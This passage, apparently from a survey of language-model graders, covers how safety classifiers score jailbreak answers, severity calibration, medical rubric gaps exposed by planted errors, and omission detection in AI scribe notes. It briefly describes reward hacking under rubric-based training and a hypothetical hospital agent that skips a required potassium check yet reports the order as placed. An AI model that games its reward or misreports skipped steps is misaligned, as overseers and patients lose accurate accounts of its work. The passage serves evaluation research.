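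A grader succeeds on a prompt only if it scores all four harmful answers above the harmless one. The table gives the average result over all prompts, from 0 to 1. A tie between the lowest harmful score and the harmless score counts as half a success, except in the refusal column. The first four graders are GPT-4o with different published grading prompts, and the next four are models trained as safety graders.

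| Grader | Refusal | Irrelevant answers | Repeated prompt | Empty agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject prompt | 0.945 | 0.864 | 0.965 | 0.632 |
| JailbreakBench prompt | 0.984 | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.506 |
| PAIR prompt | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.928 | 0.086 |
| Fine-tuning Eval prompt | 0.993 | 0.430 | 0.321 | 0.128 |
| ShieldGemma | 1.000 | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| HarmBench grader | 0.577 | 0.754 | 0.786 | 0.299 |
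| WildGuard | 0.577 | 0.297 | 0.292 | 0.292 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.533 | 0.270 | 0.428 | 0.331 |
| ROUGE-1 (recall, with stemming) | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.945 | 0.976 |

GPT-4o separated refusals from harmful answers well with every prompt, as did ShieldGemma. Several of the other trained graders did worse because they underrated the harm in answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The HarmBench grader and WildGuard, for example, often passed answers that presented harmful methods as bad examples for educational purposes.

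The useless answers caused more trouble, because some were scored as more harmful than truly harmful ones. With the Fine-tuning Eval prompt, which asks for a harm score from 1 to 5, GPT-4o gave answers that only repeated the prompt an average of 4.66. One group of truly harmful answers, which began by refusing and then complied, averaged 4.01. Irrelevant answers averaged 4.41, but this figure uses only the highest of three scores for each prompt, so a typical irrelevant answer probably scored lower.

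Yang and colleagues blame the prompt's wording, which is vague about relevance and usefulness for scores below 5. Under the StrongReject prompt, the grader is supposed to treat irrelevant or unspecific answers as refusals and score harm from 0 to 1. Its average scores for the same two kinds of answer were 0.22 and 0.02.

Clear instructions didn't always work, though. The JailbreakBench prompt states that agreement without harmful content is safe, but GPT-4o still gave the empty agreements an average of 0.96 out of 1. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer graders may handle these cases better.

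Whether a high score for an irrelevant answer is a mistake depends on whether the grader is supposed to measure the success of an attack or the danger of the text. Yang and colleagues took the irrelevant answers from other harmful prompts, so a question about stealing a puppy might get a reply about something else that is also dangerous. That reply doesn't give the attacker what they asked for, but a company wouldn't want its chatbot to send it. A repeated prompt or an empty agreement gives no help with anything harmful, so a high score for either is a mistake under both definitions.

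ROUGE-1, in the last row of the table, scored 0.823 across all the harmless categories combined, compared with 0.750 for the best of the four GPT-4o prompts. This is surprising because ROUGE-1 doesn't assess meaning. This version measures how many of the words in a harmful reference answer also appear in the answer under test. It may have done well partly by rewarding length, since a one-line agreement can't contain many of the words in a long set of instructions. It also used a reference answer, which a grader in use wouldn't normally have for a new harmful request.

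Yang and colleagues improved GPT-4o's overall score somewhat, to 0.786, with a more explicit prompt that used their three criteria and asked whether the answer added anything useful beyond the request. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 300 examples produced a higher score, 0.896, and almost eliminated the problem with empty agreements. Two-thirds of those examples had labels based on ROUGE-1 scores, so the trained grader may have learned some of the same preference for length.

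### Ordered levels of harm

HarmMetric Eval doesn't rank harmful answers against one another. The harmful-content tests by Eiras, Zhou, Dev and their colleagues sort answers into only two classes. So none of these tests can show whether a grader scores a complete weapon recipe as worse than a vague outline.

BingoGuard, a system for moderating model outputs, does have an ordered scale. Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) worked with ethics specialists to define a safe level 0 and four levels of harm for each of 11 topics, including weapons, self-harm and privacy. For invasion of privacy, an answer that only discusses the subject is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3, and instructions that someone could act on directly are level 4. The level also depends on whether the answer encourages the harm and whether it targets one person or a whole group.

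Yin and colleagues had chat models rewrite harmful answers to fit each level, and people kept only the rewrites that matched. The team used some of these rewrites to train four generators, one per level, and set the rest aside for testing. Experts checked and labelled the 988 examples in the final test set.

They found that the probability a moderation model assigned to "unsafe" was only weakly correlated with the level of harm, and that all the models tended to be overconfident about the milder answers. A developer who raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.99 therefore can't assume that the answers still flagged are the most harmful.

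A probability of "unsafe" measures a model's confidence that an answer breaks the rules, and an answer can break them obviously but mildly. A swear word, for example, may clearly violate a profanity policy without doing much damage. The models' yes/no verdicts are therefore not necessarily at fault, but it would be a mistake to treat the probability as a severity score. Yin and colleagues instead trained their own 8-billion-parameter model to predict the level of harm separately, and they report that including severity levels in training also made it better at detecting harmful answers.

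The BingoGuard scale has the same weakness as the radiology ladders, because its higher levels mostly call for more instructions, so the most harmful answers are also likely to be longer. To rule out length as an explanation, a tester could pad the milder answers with harmless background until all levels were about equally long, then check whether the predicted order still held.

### A proposed severity test for medical graders

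Tests of this kind are also rare in medicine. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 studies that used models as graders, based on searches up to January 2026. None of the studies had tested severity calibration, meaning whether a grader's scores reflect how serious an error is. Researchers have begun to test this for evaluation metrics, as with the ladder in *ReEvalMed*, but those who use graders in healthcare studies don't seem to check it routinely.

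The review proposes a framework, MedJUDGE, that would make such a test part of approving a grader. The tester would give the grader cases with known errors, ranging from minor to life-threatening. A grader whose output could affect patient care, even indirectly, could not be used while any "critical" safety property remained untested. The framework rates severity calibration as critical because a grader that confuses minor and life-threatening errors can cause great harm, and ordinary agreement figures are unlikely to reveal the problem. An earlier table in the review rates the risk only as "high", which would not prevent the grader's use.

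MedJUDGE is a proposal that nobody has yet validated. Li and colleagues suggest provisional pass marks for some of its other checks, such as less than 5% variation in scores when the order of the answers changes, but none for severity. They also don't specify how many cases to use, how to rank them, or whether scores must get worse with every increase in severity.

Those choices could decide whether a grader passes. If a hospital required the right order in 95% of cases, RadSEM would barely pass on the step from L1 to L2 in SSREE, at 95.1%. If it required a perfect chain in 95% of reports, RadSEM would fall short by 13 points.

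## Severe errors that scoring rubrics leave unmarked

A grader can mark down a severe error only if its scoring method lets it record the error. Rubrics often have no criterion that covers the error, so it doesn't lower the score, however dangerous it is.

### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, shows how this kind of scoring works. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark for Chinese medicine, HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians. The median conversation has 11 criteria. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 general ones apply to many.

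Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. The grader decides whether the answer meets each one, and a formula combines the verdicts:

Score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

Criteria with negative points describe faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a fault reduces the numerator of the scoring formula but doesn't change the denominator. The same paper classifies 76.1% of HealthBench criteria as checks that something is present and 22.5% as checks that something is absent. Most criteria therefore reward expected content, and an answer with a wrong dose can still contain nearly all of that content.

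HealthBench's developers validated their grader by comparing its verdicts on individual criteria with those of physicians. They used macro-F1, which averages a grader's performance on met and unmet criteria. GPT-4.1 scored highest and became HealthBench's standard grader. *LiveMedBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, also adopted macro-F1 to avoid the distortions of plain accuracy.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, compared English-language graders with physicians on 52 conversations from HealthBench's public grader check. The graders had a macro-F1 of 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who had 0.728 against one another. Random verdicts would get about 0.5 if half the criteria were met. The graders were not far behind the physicians, although 52 conversations is a small sample.

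Because the doctor and the grader work from the same list of criteria, comparing their judgments shows whether the grader applies the criteria as a doctor would, but not whether the criteria cover the errors that matter.

### A dangerous dose that costs no points

Here is a made-up rubric for the thyroid question, scored with the HealthBench formula.

| Criterion | Points | Clean answer | Answer with 5 milligrams |
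|---|---|---|---|
| Says to take the tablet once a day | 5 | Met | Met |
| Says to take it before breakfast | 4 | Met | Met |
| Explains what the drug does | 3 | Met | Met |
| Says what to do about a missed dose | 4 | Not met | Not met |
| Tells the patient to stop other medicines without asking a doctor | −8 | Not met | Not met |
| **Score** | | **12 / 16 = 0.75** | **12 / 16 = 0.75** |

All ten of the grader's verdicts are correct, and a doctor using the same rubric would also give both answers 0.75. The grader may even identify 5 milligrams as an overdose, but none of the five criteria covers the dose.

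If the faulty answer also gave good advice about missed doses, it would score 16 / 16, higher than the safe answer, despite the overdose. *ClinConsensus* calls this kind of scoring compensatory, because points gained in one place make up for points lost in another.

Adding a criterion for the dose might not be enough. If "gives the prescribed dose of 50 micrograms" were worth 3 points, the safe answer would score 15 / 19, or 0.79, and the answer with the overdose and the missed-dose advice would score 16 / 19, or 0.84. A 10-point penalty for exceeding the prescribed dose would work better, lowering the overdose answer's score to 6 / 16, or 0.38. A rubric therefore has to cover the dangerous error and give it enough weight.

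Bundled criteria can also hide errors. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examined criteria in HealthBench Professional, a companion benchmark for clinicians, that give full credit for "at least one of the following". If such a criterion covered the tablet's dose, timing and purpose, the answer with the overdose would get full marks for the timing alone. Splitting these criteria into separate items lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in the affected conversations. But when Dixit and Hosseini split all the bundled criteria, including those that required "all of the following", the ranking of six models didn't change. Bundling may therefore have little effect on model rankings even when it hides a dangerous error in a single answer.

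### Thirteen kinds of planted error

Farrow and colleagues tested how often real medical rubrics miss errors like this. They drew up 13 types of error from published studies of medical chatbots and revised the list with clinicians:

- **Facts:** a wrong dose, a wrong threshold for action, a wrong treatment or fabricated evidence
- **The patient's case:** a wrong diagnosis, an unsupported extra diagnosis or a missed contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment)
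- **Urgency:** too little (under-triage) or too much (over-triage)
- **Gaps:** a missing step or safeguard, or a failure to ask for needed information
- **Certainty:** overconfidence or overgeneralisation

OpenAI's o3 answered questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, which uses real cases from the internet. Two other models then judged which types of error would fit each answer, and a type was kept only if both agreed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite inserted one error at a time without regard to the rubric.

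Every edit had to pass two checks. First, a program checked its size. A dosage error, for example, could replace at most six tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-5.6 Luna then checked that the edit added exactly one error of the right type, that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read naturally. The injection model had one chance to fix a rejected edit.

Each benchmark's usual grader then scored both versions separately. This was GPT-4.1 for HealthBench and LiveMedBench, and GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional.

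| Benchmark | Pairs | Clean version higher | Tie | Faulty version higher | Paired win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks, and HealthBench Professional's win rate was barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Even the 31.1% for HealthBench probably overstates how many errors the rubrics caught. A grader that scores an unrelated criterion inconsistently can break a tie in either direction, and the faulty version scored higher in 11.2% of pairs. If this inconsistency put the clean version ahead equally often, the rubrics caught only about 20% of the errors.

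When GPT-4.1 graded all the HealthBench pairs again on another day, the result for 13% of them changed between a win, a tie and a loss. These changes largely cancelled out, so the win rate, counting every pair equally, was 0.594 on one day and 0.598 on the other.

HealthBench Professional averages 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench, so its rubrics are less likely to mention the altered fact. Dixit and Hosseini used five models to look for gaps in these rubrics. By majority vote, 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion for something the prompt clearly called for. No clinician confirmed these gaps, and the models often disagreed about which rubrics had which flaws.

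However, more criteria don't automatically help. HealthBench questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but the clean version lost more often as well as winning more often. Among pairs without a tie, the clean version won 88% of the time for questions with the fewest criteria and 68% for those with the most.

### The errors that clinicians agreed on

Farrow and colleagues recruited five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist to check whether the planted errors mattered. Each of 117 HealthBench pairs went to two reviewers, who saw the changed text highlighted and independently judged whether the change could alter the patient's diagnosis or management. Reviewers said it could in 80.3% of the 234 reviews, and the two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs.

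The table shows these reviews beside the rubric results for HealthBench. For the last column, a panel of three language models judged whether any criterion written for that question addressed the planted error. The table leaves out failures to ask for information because only six HealthBench pairs contained one.

| Error type | Reviews that said "yes" | Reviewers agreed | Paired win rate | No relevant criterion |
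|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 100% | 0.846 | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 89% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 89% | 0.761 | 47% |
| Over-triage | 72% | 44% | 0.675 | 47% |
| Missing step or safeguard | 94% | 89% | 0.615 | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 78% | 0.593 | 41% |
| Overgeneralisation | 67% | 56% | 0.552 | 64% |
| **Wrong dose** | **100%** | **100%** | **0.541** | **72%** |
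| Overconfidence | 67% | 33% | 0.541 | 79% |
| Extra diagnosis | 72% | 44% | 0.524 | 80% |
| **Wrong threshold** | **100%** | **100%** | **0.518** | **88%** |
| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 22% | 0.516 | 95% |

Every reviewer who saw a wrong dose or a wrong threshold said it could change the patient's care, but the rubrics' win rates for both types of error were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Clinical ambiguity can't explain that result, although it may matter for fabricated evidence. In one pair with fabricated evidence, the planted error was an invented study that supported a correct figure about hair transplants. Both reviewers thought it might encourage the patient to have the operation, but only one, a doctor, counted that as a change in care.

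The last column suggests a better explanation. A doctor writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can foresee that the answer should send the patient to hospital, but would find it much harder to foresee every dose and cut-off that an answer might include. Even the relevant criteria often missed dosage errors, probably because a criterion counted as relevant if it mentioned the drug, whether or not it gave the dose.

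The review is limited as evidence about severity because each percentage for the reviewers comes from only nine pairs, and the reviewers judged whether an error could change care, not how much harm it could do. The distinction between errors that could change care and trivial ones can also be fine. Farrow and colleagues illustrate threshold errors with a blood-pressure target that moves from 130/80 to 135/85, but their instructions to the checking model use the same change, in a patient with a more urgent problem, as an example of an edit too trivial to include.

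### Whether a different grader would catch more

Farrow and colleagues had three models grade another set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, with errors planted by DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Grader | Tie | Faulty version higher | Win rate, all errors | Win rate, wrong dose | Win rate, wrong threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 9.3% | 0.608 | 0.555 | 0.549 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.6% | 8.6% | 0.656 | 0.630 | 0.539 |
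| GLM 5.2 | 42.0% | 17.2% | 0.619 | 0.578 | 0.537 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did somewhat better overall and on doses, so the choice of grader makes some difference. All three models stayed close to chance on thresholds. GLM 5.2 had far fewer ties than GPT-4.1 but preferred the faulty version almost twice as often, so their win rates were similar.

Consistent benchmark scores from different graders don't rule out severe errors that the rubric leaves unmarked, because a rubric's gaps affect every grader that uses it. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), grading HealthBench answers with GPT-4.1 and with o3 led to the same conclusions about which system was better. The baseline system scored 0.644 on accuracy with one grader and 0.650 with the other.

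The win rate also depended on which model wrote the answers. With the same injection model and GPT-4.1 as the grader, it was 0.608 for o3's answers and 0.664 for those of OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker medical model. The o3 answers were more than twice as long, and errors in longer answers went unpenalised more often, but length explained less than half of the gap.

Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, in *RubricRobustness*, ran two other tests on HealthBench, reversing the meaning of some sentences in the answers or adding irrelevant ones. Scores fell sharply as they reversed more sentences. With irrelevant text, they often had to alter over 35% of the sentences to lower the score by a quarter. This isn't necessarily a safety problem, since irrelevant text may do no harm. The sharp drop from reversals is compatible with Farrow and colleagues' results, because reversing many sentences is likely to affect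 some facts that the rubric mentions, while changing one dose may affect none.

Graders can also fail to apply a criterion that the rubric includes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations by reversing the meaning of a criterion and leaving the answer unchanged, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of answers by a Gemma model and 32.2% of answers by a Llama model. Other graders may follow criteria better than the one tested here, but the results show that adding a criterion doesn't guarantee that a grader will use it.

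### What happens without the fact-checking criteria

Farrow and colleagues studied the role of specific facts more directly with MedHallu, a dataset that pairs correct answers to medical questions with convincing false ones. They used three kinds of rubric on 490 pairs. The generic rubric applied the same 12 criteria, such as "medically accurate", to every question. OpenRubrics, a rubric-writing model, produced about eight fairly general criteria per question. RubricHub, a more elaborate method, produced about 29, most of which named particular facts.

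These are the paired win rates on the 195 hard pairs, which had fooled the most models when MedHallu's creators tested them.

| Rubric | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.397 | 0.500 | 0.641 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.513 | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| RubricHub | 0.736 | 0.767 | 0.792 |

With the generic rubric, the grader had to rely on its own medical knowledge, and Qwen3 14B preferred the false answer more often than the true one. RubricHub supplied the facts, and even the smallest grader then did better than GPT-4.1 had with the generic rubric.

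Farrow and colleagues then removed the fact-checking criteria, 79% of the total, from the RubricHub rubrics. GPT-4.1's win rate on the hard pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Ties replaced wins because the grader no longer had grounds for preferring the true answer, though the false answer won no more often than before.

Part of this change may come from the shorter rubrics, since removing four-fifths of a rubric's criteria tends to produce more ties. Individual fact-checking criteria separated the two answers in 18.5% of cases, modestly more than the 15.0% for other criteria. Among criteria that at least one answer met, the fact-checking ones separated the answers about twice as often as the others.

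MedHallu also made the task unusually easy. RubricHub wrote its criteria with access to most of the research abstract that the correct answer came from. A small model that only checked whether this text supported each answer did almost as well as the rubrics. A doctor who writes a rubric for a new question has no such text, so 0.792 is better than one should expect from specific criteria in general.

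### What a rubric score certifies

A defender of HealthBench could argue that a rubric is meant to assess only the criteria it lists. Physicians chose the criteria they thought important for each conversation, so a grader that gives the same score after an edit unrelated to those criteria has followed its instructions. Farrow and colleagues also planted their errors without regard to the criteria. If models' natural errors tend to occur where physicians expect them, rubrics will catch a larger share of those errors than of the planted ones. The study didn't test natural errors, so it can't show whether this is true.

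This is a good defence of rubrics as a way to compare how well models cover the expected points, but it doesn't justify treating a high score as evidence that an answer is safe. Farrow and colleagues make the same distinction. It matters most when developers use rubric scores as a training reward, because training then does nothing to discourage errors that the rubric doesn't mention. Farrow and colleagues cite *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* as evidence that such training can make answers more complete but less factually accurate.

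### Criteria aimed at known errors

An obvious remedy is to tell the grader what to look for. Farrow and colleagues wrote a criterion with a 7-point penalty for each of their 13 error types and had GPT-4.1 apply these criteria to the HealthBench answers.

| Error type | Flagged in faulty answers | Flagged in their clean versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 90.6% | 1.1% |
| Over-triage | 86.4% | 0.0% |
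| Wrong treatment | 61.8% | 0.0% |
| Wrong dose | 30.8% | 1.4% |
| Wrong threshold | 16.7% | 1.8% |
| Missing step or safeguard | 2.2% | 0.0% |

The grader rarely raised false alarms on these criteria, but it missed about 70% of the wrong doses even though it was explicitly told to look for them. A general criterion about dosage doesn't include the correct dose, so the grader again has to rely on its own knowledge.

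The best result in the table is also the least trustworthy, because the grader seems to have reacted to the presence of a citation more than to whether the study existed. Farrow and colleagues replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, and GPT-4.1 labeled 29 of them fabricated. Its explanations sometimes called a 2026 study fictional because 2026 was in the future. It also rejected eight of ten real studies from before 2024. The low false-alarm rate on clean answers didn't reveal this problem.

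### Checking claims against outside sources

Retrieval supplies facts that neither the rubric nor the grader contains. Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims (about 32 on average), turn each claim into a Google search, and judge whether the results supported it. They tested this on 380 HealthBench pairs that had tied under the rubric.

The system picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and judged it unsupported in 87.5% of those cases, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. It caught 30 of the 36 wrong doses (83%). The errors had not affected the rubric score at all, so this is a large gain.

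However, the system also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had checked that those answers were free of errors, so some flags may have been correct. Others may have marked true statements that a quick search failed to support. If all of these flags were false alarms, the flag difference would be about 0.22, much less impressive than the detection rate suggests. Farrow and colleagues call the experiment a prototype. They considered a more thorough method, MedScore, but it produced about 170 claims per answer, too many to check within their budget.

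Better sources could reduce the false alarms, but a grader can't catch every wrong dose with general medical references. A search should reveal that 5 milligrams of levothyroxine a day is far too much. It wouldn't reveal that 60 micrograms is wrong for a patient whose doctor prescribed 50, because both are ordinary doses. The grader would need the prescription to catch that error.

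## Missing information and hidden steps

Some severe errors are omissions, so unlike a wrong dose, they don't appear in the text. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she is allergic to penicillin, and the AI scribe leaves this out of the note. Every sentence in the note may be true, yet the next doctor who reads it could prescribe the drug.

A grader that has the consultation transcript could still catch this omission by comparing the two documents. Sometimes such a comparison isn't possible. For example, a hospital's software agent might have to check a patient's potassium level before ordering more. If it skips the check and reports that it has placed the order, its report reads the same as one from an agent that did the check.

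A grader that sees only the report gets the same input in both cases, so its verdicts can differ only by random noise, and the flag difference Δ is zero on average. A better model or prompt can't change that, because the input doesn't contain the evidence.

A grader can have a respectable detection rate even when it cannot see the fault. In Mohammadi's customer-support test, four of the six kinds of planted fault left the agent's reply unchanged. In one, the agent issued a refund without the required eligibility check. Qwen2.5 14B, which saw only the customer's request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, and flagged the matching fault-free cases exactly as often. Two months later, Mohammadi ran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model. The detection rates fell to between 20% and 26%, and Δ, the difference between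 the flag rates for faulty and fault-free cases, was still zero.

### Facts missing from clinical notes

Fox and colleagues cite three human audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. To test whether graders can detect omissions, they used 495 pairs of notes from 112 consultations, each with a clean version and a faulty one. The faulty note omits a fact stated in the clean note in 293 pairs, and adds or alters a fact in the other 202.

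Eight basic graders used the same GPT-family model and covered every combination of three choices. The grader checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It gave its verdict once, or eight times with the results combined.

| What it checked | Answer | Times asked | Win rate, added or altered facts | Win rate, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
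|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
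| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The paired win rates were 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Four of the designs had no instruction to look for omissions, so their poor results aren't surprising. The other four had one and still did little better than chance.

A Gemini-family model showed the same gap with two of the designs, with win rates of 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered facts and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. But with the better design, it flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of clean ones. None of the eight GPT-based graders came close to that. Fox and colleagues couldn't switch off the Gemini model's reasoning, so they can't say whether the difference came from the model or the extra reasoning.

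LLM graders also have trouble detecting incomplete chatbot answers. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether three models could identify answers to patients that clinicians had labeled incomplete, and found AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.66. At a cut-off that caught 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review more than 90% of all answers.

People may not share this weakness. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. The task was different, so the comparison is rough.

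### Whether graders notice the omissions that matter most

The best of the eight designs did somewhat better when the missing fact was more important. Its win rate was 0.683 for critical omissions, 0.586 for supporting ones and 0.568 for peripheral ones. None of the other seven showed this gradient.

The win rate depended more on whether the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. For the same design, it was 0.690 when the fact was completely gone, 0.607 when a fragment remained, and 0.526 when the note restated the fact elsewhere.

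These two effects overlap, because 32% of the supporting omissions left a restatement behind, compared with 15% of the critical ones. If only the surviving text mattered, the mix of cases would give win rates of about 0.64 for critical omissions, 0.61 for supporting ones and 0.66 for peripheral ones. Surviving text therefore explains about a third of the gap between critical and supporting omissions. It can't explain why peripheral omissions had the lowest win rate, so the grader probably responded a little to clinical importance, although there were only 39 peripheral pairs.

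A fact can be effectively missing from a note that still states it elsewhere. In 55 of the 61 pairs of this kind that Fox and colleagues built, the surviving statement was under a different heading, so a doctor who looked for the fact where it belonged wouldn't find it.

### Why new wording and voting did not help

Fox and colleagues did the study at Composo, which builds commercial evaluation tools, and the graders they tested included their own production one. Its prompt included the line "Omissions are NOT errors", so they also tried two other versions.

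| Version of the production grader's prompt | Win rate, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| As used in production | 0.518 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Without the line about omissions | 0.505 | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| With an instruction to report omissions | 0.556 | 25.6% | 12.1% |

The explicit instruction was the only wording change in the study that raised detection without raising false alarms. Deleting the line didn't help. Even with the instruction, the grader flagged about one in eight clean notes, and its win rate stayed close to chance.

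Changes to the basic designs mostly made the graders flag more or fewer notes overall, faulty and clean notes alike. When graders gave a single yes/no answer, adding completeness to the instructions raised the share of faulty notes flagged from 9.6% to 40.3% and the share of clean notes flagged from 8.9% to 31.8%. Asking for a score instead lowered both rates. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* reports the same pattern for finer rubrics and worked examples.

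Asking a grader eight times instead of once raised the win rate on omissions by 0.036 on average. Voting can't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time. Mohammadi saw this when a grader voted three times on each reply containing an invented promise. The majority vote missed 42 of the 50 promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three votes flagged the reply.

Fox and colleagues also tried GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One rewritten prompt raised the win rate by 5.2 points over the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but lowered it by 2.3 points on 47 new ones.

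Their explanation is that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to look up. They cite AbsenceBench, a test in which language models compared an original document with an edited copy. The models were good at finding insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on deletions. AbsenceBench attributes this drop to the attention mechanism, which relates parts of the input to each other, because a gap isn't part of the input. The models did much better when markers showed where text had been removed, but no one can add such markers for a grader without already knowing what is missing.

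The problem also appears outside medicine. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) planted mistakes in lists of acceptable answers, and models that reviewed the lists caught wrongly inserted entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. Missing entries are harder to catch because the reviewer has to think of them without seeing them on the list.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

A more effective approach is to turn the open question into many specific ones. Fox and colleagues built a system that does this in three steps:

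1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The grader decides whether each fact is present in the note.

For the patient with the penicillin allergy, the last step includes checking whether the note records it. The system flags a note if any critical fact is missing. It flagged 72 of the 293 notes with omissions (24.6%) and 3 of the 112 clean notes (2.7%). It flagged 39.7% of the notes with a critical omission.

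The rule for combining the answers strongly affected how many omissions the system caught. As with medical rubrics, an overall score can hide an omission that could hurt the patient. When the system scored notes by the share of facts present, clean notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the score. On a held-out set of 131 notes with omissions, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% and the overall score caught 7.6%, at the same false-alarm rate.

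The other successful method was a GEPA prompt that told the grader to list the facts in the transcript and then check them, all in a single call. At first it worked no better than an ordinary prompt, because the grader had no reasoning budget and could write at most 1,024 tokens, too few to carry out the procedure. With more tokens, the grader flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions, 58.9% of notes with a critical omission, and 6.2% of clean notes.

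The single prompt costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the three-step system when each consultation has only one note. But the three-step system identifies the missing fact, while the single prompt returns only a score, so a reviewer has to find what is missing.

Fox and colleagues chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results. This probably didn't inflate the three-step system's figures, since the system caught 27.8% of the omissions that weren't used to choose its rule. A more serious concern is that the system resembles the method they used to build the test, which also started by listing facts from the transcript. A simpler fact-checking recipe with different prompts had a similar win rate on omissions, which suggests that the approach works more generally. But that recipe flagged 98.7% of clean notes, because it expected each note to contain about 62 facts.

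A physician reviewed ten notes on which the three-step system and the best basic grader disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the three-step system on all ten. The physician was one of the paper's authors, who also designed the system, but they have released the prompts and verdicts for others to check.

The three-step system and the single prompt both miss most omissions. When the note restated the missing fact elsewhere, the three-step system flagged none of 57 notes and the single prompt flagged four. The three-step system would also need a second grader to catch invented facts, which it detects poorly because adding a false statement doesn't remove any true ones.

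### What a larger reasoning budget changed

The improvement might have come from more reasoning by the grader. Fox and colleagues tested this by leaving several prompts unchanged and giving the grader a reasoning budget. They measured win rates on the 131 held-out omissions.

| Grader | No reasoning budget | High reasoning budget |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt about support and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
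| Plain prompt with a list of the facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Handwritten prompt focused on omissions | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| GEPA's prompt | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 | Not tested |

Reasoning helped the plain prompt and GEPA's prompt but made little difference to the handwritten one. Even with both the list and the larger budget, a grader that gave one overall score did worse than a grader without extra reasoning that gave a separate verdict on each fact. Without extra reasoning, the list accounted for about a third of the gap between the plain prompt and the separate verdicts.

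More reasoning also improved detection of added or altered facts, so it didn't close the gap between those errors and omissions. This part of the test had only 20 such pairs, too few to measure the change precisely.

With reasoning, the plain prompt and GEPA's prompt had almost the same win rate. GEPA's prompt was useful as a detector because it gave nearly all clean notes exactly 10 out of 10, so any lower score could flag an error. Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the plain prompt also gives clean notes a consistent 10.

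### Why the thresholds failed on real notes

The team then ran three graders on 261 notes written by commercial scribes. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 and found no errors in the other 174. The team used the same flagging rules as for the constructed notes.

| Grader | Omissions flagged, constructed notes | Clean notes flagged, constructed notes | Omissions flagged, real notes | Notes without known errors flagged, real notes |
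|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best basic design | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
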